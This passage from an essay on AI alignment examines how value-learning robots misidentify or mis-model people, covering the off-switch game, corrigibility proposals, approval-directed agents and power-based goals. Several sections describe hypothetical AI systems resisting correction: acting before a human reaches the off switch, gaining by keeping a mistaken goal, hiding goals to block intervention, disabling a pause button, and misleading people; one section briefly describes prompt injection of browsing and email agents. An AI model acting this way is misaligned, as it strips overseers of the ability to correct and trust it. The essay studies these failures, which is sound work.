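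In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is a different task from classifying them correctly. Any computer can tell that two images differ by comparing their pixels, but the pixels alone don't determine whether both belong in the class "smile". That depends on which rule the machine learned from its examples, and many rules fit the same examples. If there were only ten possible images and people had labelled seven, there would be 2³ = 8 ways to label the other three, all consistent with the training data. In reality there are far more possible images, and nearly all of them go unlabelled. If the examples include smiles, frowns, cats and boats but no molecular smileys, a rule that counts the smileys as smiles can still fit every example.

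He also argued that the correct rule depends on what people want it for. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. On this account, Hibbard found it obvious that molecular smileys don't count as smiles because he knew he didn't want a machine to make them.

In a mailing-list message of June 2006, Hibbard replied that humans agree very broadly about what a human is, and that a capable machine would learn to agree with them if its training rewarded agreement. He also withdrew the part of his proposal that hard-wired recognition of humans and their emotions, because he now thought the machine should keep learning to recognize them as humans change.

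Hibbard's point about recognition has held up well. Current language models can explain that a molecular smiley is not a happy person. But a system's ability to answer a question correctly doesn't determine what it pursues. Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, makes this point in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). She used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would not recognize that it should spare a house of cards. Today's models do recognize this, but she now worries that engineers have no reliable way to make that knowledge the target of training. They instead train the model on a reward learned from human feedback, and that reward can differ from what the model has learned about what people want.

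Yudkowsky also objected that a machine rewarded for agreement must recognise agreement. It could manufacture things that its classifier mistakes for programmers saying yes. The machine would then count these false people among the humans whose consensus defines happiness, instead of among the happy humans.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard conceded a different fault, that the machine would modify real humans to make them easier to satisfy. He wrote that his two-agent design had replaced the old idea, and from then on he considered the argument about smiley faces moot. That conclusion seems premature, because the actor in the new design must still match each person on its list to the right structure in its model, and a wrong match would again give a vote to something that isn't a person.

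### Leaving somebody out

Ada rates plan A at 0.9 and plan B at 0.3, while Ben rates A at 0.1 and B at 0.8. If the robot counts both of them, A averages (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.50 and B averages (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55, so it chooses B. If it leaves Ben out, it uses only Ada's ratings and chooses A, despite Ben's rating of 0.1.

If the robot omits a person, the harm to that person is limited only by the worst outcome available. Suppose plan C is worth 0.91 to Ada and 0 to Ben. It averages 0.455 and ranks last if the robot counts both people, but it scores 0.91 and ranks first if the robot omits Ben. The robot then leaves Ben with 0 to gain 0.01 for Ada. Ada's concern for Ben might protect him, but only if the robot has learned of it and she knows what the plan does to him.

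A robot that is unsure whether Ben is a person protects him less than one might expect. Let q be the robot's probability that Ben is a person. Plan A is worth 0.50q + 0.90(1 − q), and plan B is worth 0.55q + 0.30(1 − q), so the robot chooses B only if q is above about 0.92. A robot that is 90% sure Ben is a person still chooses A, as if he weren't one, because B is worth only 0.05 more if he is counted, while A is worth 0.6 more if he is left out.

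An agent may also benefit from removing someone from the average. Hibbard warned in a 2001 column that maximising average happiness could reward a machine for the deaths of unhappy people. If two people rate their lives at 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, and it rises to 0.9 when the second person dies. In the 2006 message, Hibbard suggested counting the dead at the unhappiest possible value, here 0, so that the death lowers the average to 0.45. This works only for people the machine has already counted, so it would not help Ben.

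People make a similar mistake when they dehumanise others, either by misinterpreting them or by losing concern for them. People tend to see a hostile group as more uniform, coherent and organised than it is, and someone who misreads the group's motives will also predict its behaviour badly. But a prison guard may feel nothing for a prisoner and still recognise that he is trying to escape. Similarly, a robot can predict Ben's every move, treating him as a complicated obstacle, and give his preferences no weight. Tests of how well it predicts Ben would not reveal the omission.

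The opposite tendency is to attribute motives to the weather, the stock market or a teddy bear. People seem to use the same ability to understand a friend as to feel sorry for the bear. If so, making it stricter would reduce mistakes about bears but increase those about people. A robot's person detector has the same trade-off. A lower threshold counts the television character as a person, while a higher one may miss Ben asleep under a blanket.

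### Crediting actions to the wrong person

The robot can also count exactly the right people but learn the wrong things about them. Suppose it is trying to find out whether Ada likes the house warm or cool. Over a week, Ada sets the thermostat to cool four times, and Ben sets it to warm six times. Each setting matches the preference of the person who chose it with probability 0.8, because people sometimes turn the dial the wrong way or have a special reason to choose the other setting. The robot starts with odds of 1 to 1 between warm and cool.

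By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. Ada chooses a warm setting with probability 0.8 if she likes warmth and 0.2 if she likes it cool, so each warm setting multiplies the odds that she likes warmth by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Each cool setting divides them by 4.

If the robot credits all ten settings to Ada:

- six warm settings multiply the odds for warmth by 4⁶ = 4,096
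- four cool settings divide them by 4⁴ = 256
- the odds are 4,096 / 256 = 16 to 1, a probability of 16 / 17, or 94%, that she likes warmth

If the agent attributes each setting to the person who chose it, only the four cool settings are evidence about Ada's preference. The odds that Ada prefers cool are then 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. This is nearly the opposite of what the agent concludes when it misidentifies people, even though the ten events and the cameras are the same.

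A cautious designer might have the robot account for its uncertainty about who turned the dial. Suppose it gives each setting a 40% chance of being Ada's, which is the true share, and assumes everyone else's settings are equally likely to be warm or cool. A warm setting then has probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62 if Ada likes warmth, and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38 if she doesn't. Each warm setting multiplies the odds that she likes warmth by 0.62 / 0.38 ≈ 1.63. There are two more warm settings than cool ones, so the odds are about 1.63² ≈ 2.66 to 1. The robot still gives a 73% probability to the wrong answer, that Ada likes warmth, because it treats the other person's settings as random when he has a preference of his own.

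Agents built on language models make attribution errors too. Such an agent usually receives its user's request, the web pages it opens and the messages it reads as one long text, with markers showing where each part came from. During 2025 and 2026, security researchers repeatedly got browsing, email and coding agents to follow instructions planted in a page or message as if the user had given them. Developers train models to give such text less authority than the user's own words, which makes the error rarer but doesn't eliminate it. In assistance-game terms, other people's words have entered the input reserved for the human's actions. These errors are worse than the thermostat errors in one respect. Ben isn't trying to impersonate Ada, but someone who plants an instruction can choose the wording most likely to be mistaken for the user's, so an error rate measured on ordinary pages is a poor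 guide to the rate on pages written to deceive.

### The right person, wrongly modelled

Suppose the robot now always knows which actions are Ada's. It must still infer her preferences from them, and for that it needs a model of how she chooses. Steinhardt and Evans, who examined this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, describe three things such a model can get wrong: the person's actions, the information she has, and her long-term plans.

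Even with a clear video, it can be hard to tell what someone did. If a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex, it is debatable whether the blow was an action that reflects his values. A program that labels actions in video will label the blow one way or the other, but the learning algorithm never observes the mental process that would show whether the label was right.

People act on what they believe, so inferring their preferences from their actions requires knowing what information they had. If somebody walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes she knew this will conclude that she wanted a walk. Somebody who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe in it, have picked up the wrong packet or like the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

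*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies a related case, in which a person plans with a simplified picture of her surroundings. In its example, a woman prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She could reach the bakery, which is in a courtyard, by walking through an unlocked building, but she assumes all buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. In a simulated version with three small mazes, the person reached her preferred goal in only one. A standard algorithm assigned a high probability to her preferring the other goal. An algorithm that inferred her picture of the maze together with her preferences identified the preferred goal correctly. A hundred human participants who watched the same routes made inferences much closer to the second algorithm's.

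Rane and colleagues also quote a bound on how much performance an observer can lose by ignoring the simplified picture. The loss is at most

γ × R / (1 − γ)² × d,

where γ discounts later rewards, R is the largest reward in a single step, and d is the largest difference between the real probabilities and those the person plans with, summed over next states. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and d = 0.1, the loss could be as large as 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. The most anyone can earn in total is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A small misunderstanding of what Ada knows therefore leaves almost no guarantee, although it need not do any damage in a particular case.

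Long-term plans are hard to infer because a wrong explanation can predict behavior nearly as well as the right one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine somebody who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99% of the time. A system that models her actual goal could reach 100%, but a few small mistakes about the details would bring it below 99%. In that case, engineers who select for accuracy will choose the system that would give her boring tasks for the rest of her life.

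#### How large the distortion can get

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred preferences. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that it can lead to a large one, but that under some assumptions it leads only to a small one. They represent a reward as a list of numbers θ, such as how much Ada values warmth and quiet. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual behavior and the model's predictions.

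Their negative result applies when actions are continuous, like turning a dial to any temperature. For any finite set of observations, any assumed model of the person and any divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that divergence of the model in every situation and for every reward. This person's most likely actions are exactly those observed, but their real θ is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate values of θ.

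The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the actions in the data. With a continuous dial, a person could be oddly fond of exactly 19.37°C in a way that barely affects her overall behaviour, and the data could consist of that one setting. Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived and unlikely in practice.

Their positive result requires the probability of each action to be strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If the condition holds with a constant c > 0, then

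expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence.

Halving the divergence halves the bound, so a more accurate human model reliably gives better inferences. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that violate the condition. But in their experiments with small grid worlds and a moon-landing game, one of which used data from real people, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward.

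The result is encouraging about mistakes in modelling a person's psychology, but much less so about mistakes in identifying the person. Suppose Ada likes it cool, so she would choose warm 20% of the time, and the robot's model puts this at 25%. The divergence is about 0.007. If the robot instead credits Ben's settings to her, it sees "Ada" choose warm 60% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.38. This is more than 50 times as large, and the bound grows in proportion. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify the true θ if the model were right, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards. They bound the error in the reward, but not its effect on an agent's behavior. They point out that some environments amplify small disagreements between two rewards, which is a serious limitation if a planner searches for high scores.

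*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that quite mild departures from the assumed model of human behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Researchers usually assume that people choose optimally, or that they choose better actions with higher probability according to one of two standard formulas, but real people don't exactly fit any of these models. The paper characterises how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given size. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Hong and colleagues get their reassuring bound by ruling out the kinds of behaviour that cause these large errors.

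#### Feedback about what someone believes happened

Ada may also rate the robot's behavior directly. Her rating reflects what she thinks the robot did, as when evaluators praised a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to model what the evaluator believes happened and treat the rating as feedback on that. If Ada thinks the hand grasped the ball, her approval is evidence that she likes grasping, and the robot should learn to grasp.

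Lang and Forré assume that a person assigns values to certain features of what happened and adds those values up. Suppose the features are "the hand grasped the ball", worth r₁ to Ada, and "the hand is near the ball", worth r₂. If she believes both are true and gives a rating of 1, then r₁ + r₂ = 1. This rating leaves it ambiguous whether she cares only about grasping, only about nearness, or about some mixture. If she also watches a clip in which she believes the hand is near the ball without grasping it, and rates it 0, then r₂ = 0 and r₁ = 1. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when her beliefs about the clips cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

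This assumes that the robot knows which features Ada thinks in and what she believes about each clip. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify this exactly. They show that a richer model is enough if its features translate into hers in a way that preserves her beliefs. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained network but haven't yet tested this.

### What happens to the off switch

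These errors might all be acceptable if Ada could always stop the robot. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) gives a reason to expect that she could. A robot that is unsure what Ada wants, but knows that she knows, has its own reason to let her switch it off.

The reasoning is the same as for moving Ada to the sunny bedroom, which was worth 20 if the robot did not ask first and 60 if it did. Giving her the chance to switch the robot off before the move is also worth 60, because she will do so in exactly the cases where the move would have done harm. If she instead makes the wrong decision with probability e, giving her that chance is worth 60 − 100e, which is more than the 20 from going ahead as long as e is below 0.4.

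Now suppose the robot mistakes Ben for its principal, while Ada is still beside the switch. The value of the move then depends on what Ben wants. Assume the numbers stay the same and Ada's decision carries no information about his wishes. If the robot expects her to stop it half the time, waiting is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10, less than the 20 from going ahead. The robot therefore has a reason to act before she can reach the switch. It is as uncertain as before about what its principal wants, but that uncertainty no longer leads it to defer to Ada.

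Milli and colleagues extended the analysis in 2017 to a robot that receives orders and decides whether to obey them. They proved that a robot with correct probabilities for what the human wants serves the human at least as well, on average, when it departs from orders as when it obeys. This result depends mostly on the probabilities being correct.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of failure in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the original assistance game. A robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky path is therefore worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error that changes the minus sign to a plus, so it calculates the value as 2 or 54.

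The faulty robot prefers the risky path for both values of θ, so it makes the same decision even if it listens to the human and updates its probability for θ perfectly. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the human's expected result is negative whatever orders she gives. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

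Hard-wiring the shutdown command helps. The human orders the safe path and shuts the robot down if it takes the other one. She gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the faulty robot finds a route that avoids the place where the command works. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a sound robot shut down, so the human gets nothing. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off. It fails if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly better off, for instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

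The robot's error in this game is a wrong sign, but Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause the same problem, and a wrong principal would too. In each case the robot is uncertain only about the questions its designers thought of, and evidence about those questions can't correct an error elsewhere. Milli and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in which the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps and then checks whether its model predicts the human's orders well. This would catch a badly wrong model but might miss one that predicts a person's behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100.

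Researchers disagree about whether a robot should treat shutdown as evidence about what people want. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Milli and colleagues consider this a useful feature, while Carey considers it a bug. Making the robot more uncertain about its reward doesn't settle the disagreement, because too much uncertainty makes the robot do its job badly, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out. Carey has the stronger argument on safety, because an off switch is meant for cases in which other safeguards have failed, and a wrong model of the human is one of those cases.

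Identifying humans correctly may not be enough either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function makes an agent satisfy five standard criteria for accepting correction across all problems in which the agent can switch itself off, tamper with its own reward or cause a catastrophe.

### Why these errors are unlike a bad forecast

If the robot wrongly predicts rain, it carries an unnecessary umbrella. Its goal stays the same, and it does better by its own standard once somebody corrects the forecast. But if the robot is wrong about whom to serve or what they want, its goal changes, and correcting the mistake doesn't help it do better by the standard it had before the correction.

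Misidentifying humans changes what the robot pursues. Suppose it has mistaken Ben for its principal and chooses plan B, which he rates at 0.8. Better forecasts and a more thorough search would only make it better at pleasing Ben.

More data can also entrench these errors. Suppose the thermostat record grows from ten settings to a hundred in the same proportions, with 60 warm settings by Ben and 40 cool ones by Ada. The robot that gives each setting a 40% chance of being Ada's, and treats the rest as coin tosses, now has 20 more warm settings than cool ones. Its odds for warmth are 1.63²⁰, or roughly 18,000 to 1. Its confidence in the wrong answer has risen from 73% to more than 99.99%.

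A robot that allows for a second person with his own preference does better with the same data. If Ada likes cool and Ben likes warm, the chance of a warm setting is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56. The chance is 0.44 if Ada likes warm and Ben likes cool, 0.8 if both like warm, and 0.2 if both like cool. If the robot starts by treating these four combinations as equally likely, it is about 51% sure that Ada likes cool after ten settings and 99% sure after a hundred. It succeeds because the true combination is among its hypotheses and because it knows that Ada makes only 40% of the settings. If it believed she made 60%, the same calculation would make it 99% sure that she liked warm.

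Steinhardt and Evans give a similar example about procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. By the sixth day, a model that assumes she is rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally writes it, the model attributes all her behavior to noise, and its estimate returns to about where it started. A model that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring. If the robot had acted on the first model's estimate on day six, perhaps by clearing her desk, the correction would have come too late.

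The agent may even gain by keeping the error. Suppose Ada is about to correct the robot that serves Ben, after which it would choose plan A, which Ben rates at 0.1. By the robot's present goal, the correction would lower the value of the outcome from 0.8 to 0.1, so preventing that loss of 0.7 is worth almost any small effort. This incentive depends on how the designers wrote the goal. If the goal refers to "my principal, whoever that turns out to be", evidence that this is Ada helps the robot pursue it. If the goal refers to Ben, the robot can know that the engineers meant Ada and still lose by being corrected.

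Dragan's talk describes the same incentive in trained models. A model that pursues a goal it knows people don't want can succeed on a large scale only by hiding the goal and stopping people from intervening. A model that believes people want what it is doing has no reason to hide, so people will have many chances to notice the mistake and correct it. The care robot that mistakes Ben for its principal is therefore less dangerous than one that has discovered its mistake and kept the goal, at least if the mistaken robot also understands that people want to be asked before it does anything important. Dragan adds that feedback can reward the wrong goal without any malice. For example, an assistant that can't find a free table replaces somebody else's reservation with its user's, and the user, who sees only the booking, gives it a good rating.

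### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

In 2018, a system with a much simpler goal than satisfying human preferences misidentified a person. A self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management.

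Made-up numbers show why the lost positions mattered. If someone is 4.7 m to the side of the car's path and half a second later is 4.0 m to the side, she is approaching at 1.4 m per second and will be in front of the car in about three seconds. With only the second position, the software can't calculate her speed and has to guess it from the label. It might assume that an unknown object stands still and that a bicycle travels along its lane. With either assumption, it would fail to predict that she will walk in front of the car.

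To meet its goal of not hitting her, the car needed to know her position, size and speed, but not that she was a person. Its label for her did harm because the engineers had made the prediction of her path depend on it. Keeping her earlier positions whenever the label changed would have fixed this, without anyone having to define a human. Engineers can also specify the car's response directly. Hibbard describes self-driving cars of that period as following cautious rules written by their designers, such as waiting for pedestrians near a junction to cross.

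The care robot needs the label to determine whose ratings enter the average and whose actions count as evidence of what they want. Its sensors won't reliably expose a labeling mistake. When a car wrongly predicts that an object will stand still, the next few scans show the object moving. But if the robot leaves Ben out of the average and chooses plan A, all its predictions can still be correct, including the prediction that Ben will be miserable.

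## Goals that depend less on finding and modelling humans

To serve Ada's preferences, the robot has to know who she is, which actions are hers, and how her actions relate to what she wants. Designers could choose a goal that depends less on the world model. The robot could act on predictions of what Ada would approve of, obey a fixed command channel, or keep people's options open without needing to know what they prefer. It could also use a looser test for whom to protect than for whom to serve. All of these approaches still require the robot to identify something correctly.

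### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano's case for relying on predictions begins with a simplified problem from his Arbital post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. An AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thinks even this problem is wide open.

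A perfectly accurate model of Ada only lets the robot copy her, mistakes included, although researchers usually treat a more accurate model as a better one. To do better than she does, the robot must know which of her actions are mistakes. Suppose she lights the heater on nine cold evenings out of ten. She may always want it and sometimes forget, or she may enjoy a cool room now and then. The robot should light the heater on the tenth evening if she forgot and leave it off if she wanted the room cool, but her table of behaviour is the same in both cases.

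Christiano accepts that the usual simple models of human error can work for driving, but doubts they can for designing a city or running a company. He thinks describing how people depart from rationality may be as hard as describing their behaviour completely. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports his pessimism, because it also starts from a complete policy.

### Acting on predicted approval

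Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, so he proposes an agent that needs little else. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to actually rate anything. Arthur doesn't score outcomes, so his goal needs no utility function over states of the world.

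The result depends on how Hugh rates actions. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh's ratings should instead reflect what is at stake. If he gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.995 to waiting and 0 to a fatal crossing, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting has 0.995, so Arthur waits.

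In the version that learns from examples, Hugh sometimes enters a rating for an action, and Arthur learns to predict these entries. This removes the need to find Hugh in the world model, but somebody must ensure that the entries are his. Suppose Ada would rate closing the window at 0.9 and leaving it open at 0.3, while Ben would rate them at 0.2 and 0.9. If Ben enters 60% of the ratings and the system doesn't record who entered them, it will learn these averages:

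- closing the window: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48
- leaving it open: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.66

The robot leaves the window open, as it might if it had credited Ben's actions to Ada.

Correcting such a mistake may be easier, however. Unlike a robot whose goal refers to Ben, an approval-directed robot that learned from Ben lets engineers redirect it to Ada if it predicts that he would approve. If Ben is an honest guest, he would. Christiano argues that this design fails gracefully. In his example, if the overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent, Arthur, works carelessly but doesn't scheme against him. This is plausible for a careless overseer, but the design offers little protection against a malicious one, who might approve of the agent resisting correction.

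### The exchange with Taylor

Christiano and the researcher Jessica Taylor disagreed about whether designers should work on ontology identification, the problem of matching a person's concepts to the AI's. Taylor had included it in her attempt to break the problem of learning values into parts. Christiano replied that solving goal inference would also deal with ontology identification, but solving ontology identification wouldn't help much with goal inference. He added that the methods he knew for avoiding goal inference avoid ontology identification too, because they express everything in terms of human behaviour.

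Taylor mostly agreed about the dependence, but she argued for continuing because simple versions of ontology identification could help with concrete physical tasks such as making diamond, and because she saw few promising ways to work on goal inference directly. She then became more interested in methods that use an AI's better predictions without using its internal representation.

Taylor also worried that an AI would need to learn a complicated concept of human autonomy before it could avoid manipulating people. Christiano answered that people predictably refuse actions that take away their autonomy, so any model that reproduces their behaviour well will predict those refusals. Taylor accepted this for a system that learns abstract preferences well, but she still wanted some reason to expect that a system could represent the preference for autonomy at all.

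Christiano's approach therefore removes the ontology mapping from the goal, but the underlying problem remains. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he says that a formal definition of approval needs definitions of "the user" and "upon reflection", and he relates the first to ontology identification. He would rather train on real examples than write either definition. The user is then whoever supplies the ratings, and reflection is whatever those people did before giving them.

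### The limit of what people can judge

The drawback of relying on approval is that an action must look good to both the agent and the overseer. On Arbital, Christiano writes that the less capable of the two limits the quality of the agent's decisions. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

Christiano hopes to raise this limit by giving the overseer more time, powerful computers and AI assistants. The overseer may also judge small steps, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next, so that many simple judgements together produce better play than his own. Judging an action also takes less knowledge than judging a whole future. If an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it given what the AI knows,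 without finding out where the diamond is.

That can still be a lot. In the example of the faulty heater, Ada's approval protects her only if she takes into account the carbon monoxide the robot has detected, so somebody has to explain the reading to her. Christiano considers it an open question whether AI assistants can inform people well enough. Training on real ratings also limits reflection to perhaps a week and gives a system some incentive to propose actions that distort the judgement of anyone who looks at them.

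### Obeying a fixed channel

Suppose instead that the robot's goal is to carry out commands from a panel beside Ada's bed. Its world model must represent the panel, but it doesn't have to classify Ada as a person or identify which movements in the room are hers. The robot would also keep following the panel's commands after becoming confident about what Ada wants, whereas a robot using PreDCA would stop deferring to her.

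The robot still has to interpret the commands using its world model. "Close the window" requires only that it recognise the window and tell whether it is closed, but "Make me comfortable" would again require it to learn Ada's preferences.

The goal must also prevent the robot from controlling its own commands. If it gets credit for each command it obeys, it could press the easiest button itself, or frighten Ada into pressing it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) starts from the requirement that an agent follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. It defines a version called shutdown instructability and shows that this implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, continued human autonomy and no harm to the user. But even if commands come through a fixed channel, the robot needs some model of Ada to tell whether it is explaining a danger to her or manipulating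 her.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* protects the channel with a goal made up of five scores, ranked in order: deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower-ranked score can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. Suppose the scores ranked below switch access can add at most 1 in total, and blocking the switch lowers the access score by at least 0.1. If access has a weight above 10, blocking the switch loses more than those scores can add. The paper proves its guarantee for a version of the off-switch game and extends it to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, allowing for small errors in learning and planning. The proof covers how the agent treats the human at the switch, so someone else has to ensure that the right human is there.

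*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) goes further and proposes training language models and similar systems with the single overriding objective of empowering a designated principal to guide and correct them. Potham and Harms plan to compare several ways of representing the principal, including a written description, the conversation history, an external memory and changes to the model's weights. They would test each for accuracy, stability and resistance to manipulation. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't yet report which method works. If the system learns about its principal from conversation, someone who joins the conversation could also change its representation of whom it serves.

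Whether such a system does good or harm depends on its principal. Potham and Harms give a training example in which a principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and they class an agent that refuses as not corrigible. They therefore want institutions to certify principals, audit systems and make principals legally liable. They also want technical limits on certain harmful actions, whatever the principal commands.

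Even a secure channel leaves doubt about how long a command lasts. The post *why should corrigible agents favor the present* observes that every command takes time to arrive, so an agent that obeyed only its present principal would obey no commands. If the agent assumes that the principal still wants what she ordered, it is guessing her wishes, which the channel was meant to avoid. If at nine Ada orders the window closed and then falls asleep, the robot needs a rule for what to do when the room gets too hot at three. Designers could give every command an expiry time, but they would have to choose it without knowing what will happen in the meantime.

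The remaining identification problem is a matter of physical and institutional security. A cryptographic signature can prove that a command came from Ada's key, but not that Ada was holding the key or that nobody was threatening her. Somebody also has to decide who gets the key if she becomes too ill to use it. Banks and hospitals have long dealt with such problems, though imperfectly, and a lock or a list of authorised people is much easier to inspect than a neural network's concept of "Ada".

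### Keeping people's options open

A robot could also try to increase what people are able to do, without learning what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2025) define such a goal in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They avoid inferring people's actual goals because preferences change and can't be determined from behaviour. The robot instead considers a wide range of goals a person might have, each of which is to reach some set of states.

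Let V(g) be the probability that a person would achieve goal g if she had it. Her power, with the setting Heitzig and Potham used in their experiment, is

W = log₂ X, where X = Σ V(g)²,

and the sum runs over all possible goals g. If Ada can reliably bring about any one of four outcomes, then X = 4 and she has 2 bits of power. If she can reach each of the four only with probability 1/2, then X = 4 × 1/4 = 1 and she has 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable choices count for more.

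The probabilities depend on how well people choose. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person acts partly from habit and is otherwise more likely to pick better actions. Too many options then reduce her power because she makes more mistakes. With their formula and a rationality parameter of 3, the robot would offer about 19 options. They also assume that she prepares for the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. This gives the robot a reason to make commitments, for instance by labelling its buttons and always doing what the labels say.

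The robot adds up 1/X for each person and tries to keep the total low over time, which protects people with few options. Suppose Ada and Ben can each choose between two outcomes, for a total of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If Ada loses her choice, her term rises to 1, and the total stays above 1 however many options Ben gains. The robot maximises softly, meaning it usually but not always takes the action with the best score. Heitzig and Potham chose soft maximisation partly to limit the damage if their metric leaves out something important about power.

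They tested the goal in a small grid world with one robot and one human. A locked door stood between the human and the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, and every open square counted as a possible destination. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The experiment shows that helpful behaviour can emerge without the robot inferring what a person wants. The grid contained only one human and nothing the robot could have mistaken for a human, so the experiment couldn't test how the robot shares power among several people or whether it can tell humans from other things.

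Heitzig and Potham also analysed simple situations mathematically. They found that the robot would ask for confirmation before an irreversible action and would usually split resources equally. But it might mislead people about one another's behaviour if that increased those people's power, and it might disable its own pause button if it considered itself very empowering.

#### Who has power, according to the robot

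The metric takes the set of humans and each human's possible actions as given. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that who counts as human may become an issue in very large settings, as with any other approach. It can also be an issue in a setting as small as Ada's living room.

Suppose the window can be open or closed and the heater on or off, giving four outcomes. Ada can bring about any of them, so her X is 4 and her term is 1/4. If the robot also counts the mannequin, it must work out how likely the mannequin is to achieve each possible goal. The mannequin can't influence anything, and the robot assumes Ada is equally likely to want any of the four outcomes, so each of the mannequin's goals comes true with probability 1/4. Its X is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, and its term is 4.

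- If Ada keeps her choices, the total is 1/4 + 4 = 4.25.
- If the robot fixes the window and the heater permanently, one outcome is certain. Both terms are 1, and the total is 2.

The robot acts to keep the total low, so it takes away Ada's choices. Without the mannequin, the total would be 1/4 if the robot left her choices alone and 1 if it took them away, so it would leave them alone. This result depends on the goals the designers attribute to the mannequin. If those goals concerned only the mannequin's own place in the corner, its term would be 1 in both cases and Ada would keep her choices. A real person who couldn't influence the room would have the same effect as the mannequin, so the metric is partly at fault.

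Ben loses his protection if the robot leaves him out of the total. If Ada has four options and Ben has two, the total is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. Taking one of Ben's options to give Ada a fifth would raise the total to 1/5 + 1 = 1.2, so the robot doesn't do it. If the robot counts only Ada, the same change lowers the total from 0.25 to 0.2, so the robot makes it and leaves Ben with one option.

Mistakes about what people can do matter too. If the robot believes that Ada can turn a stiff key, it counts the rooms behind the door among her options even though she can't reach them. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models, especially in the parts that describe human behaviour. Their goal makes it less important to know what Ada wants but more important to know what she can do.

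### Protecting more people than the robot serves

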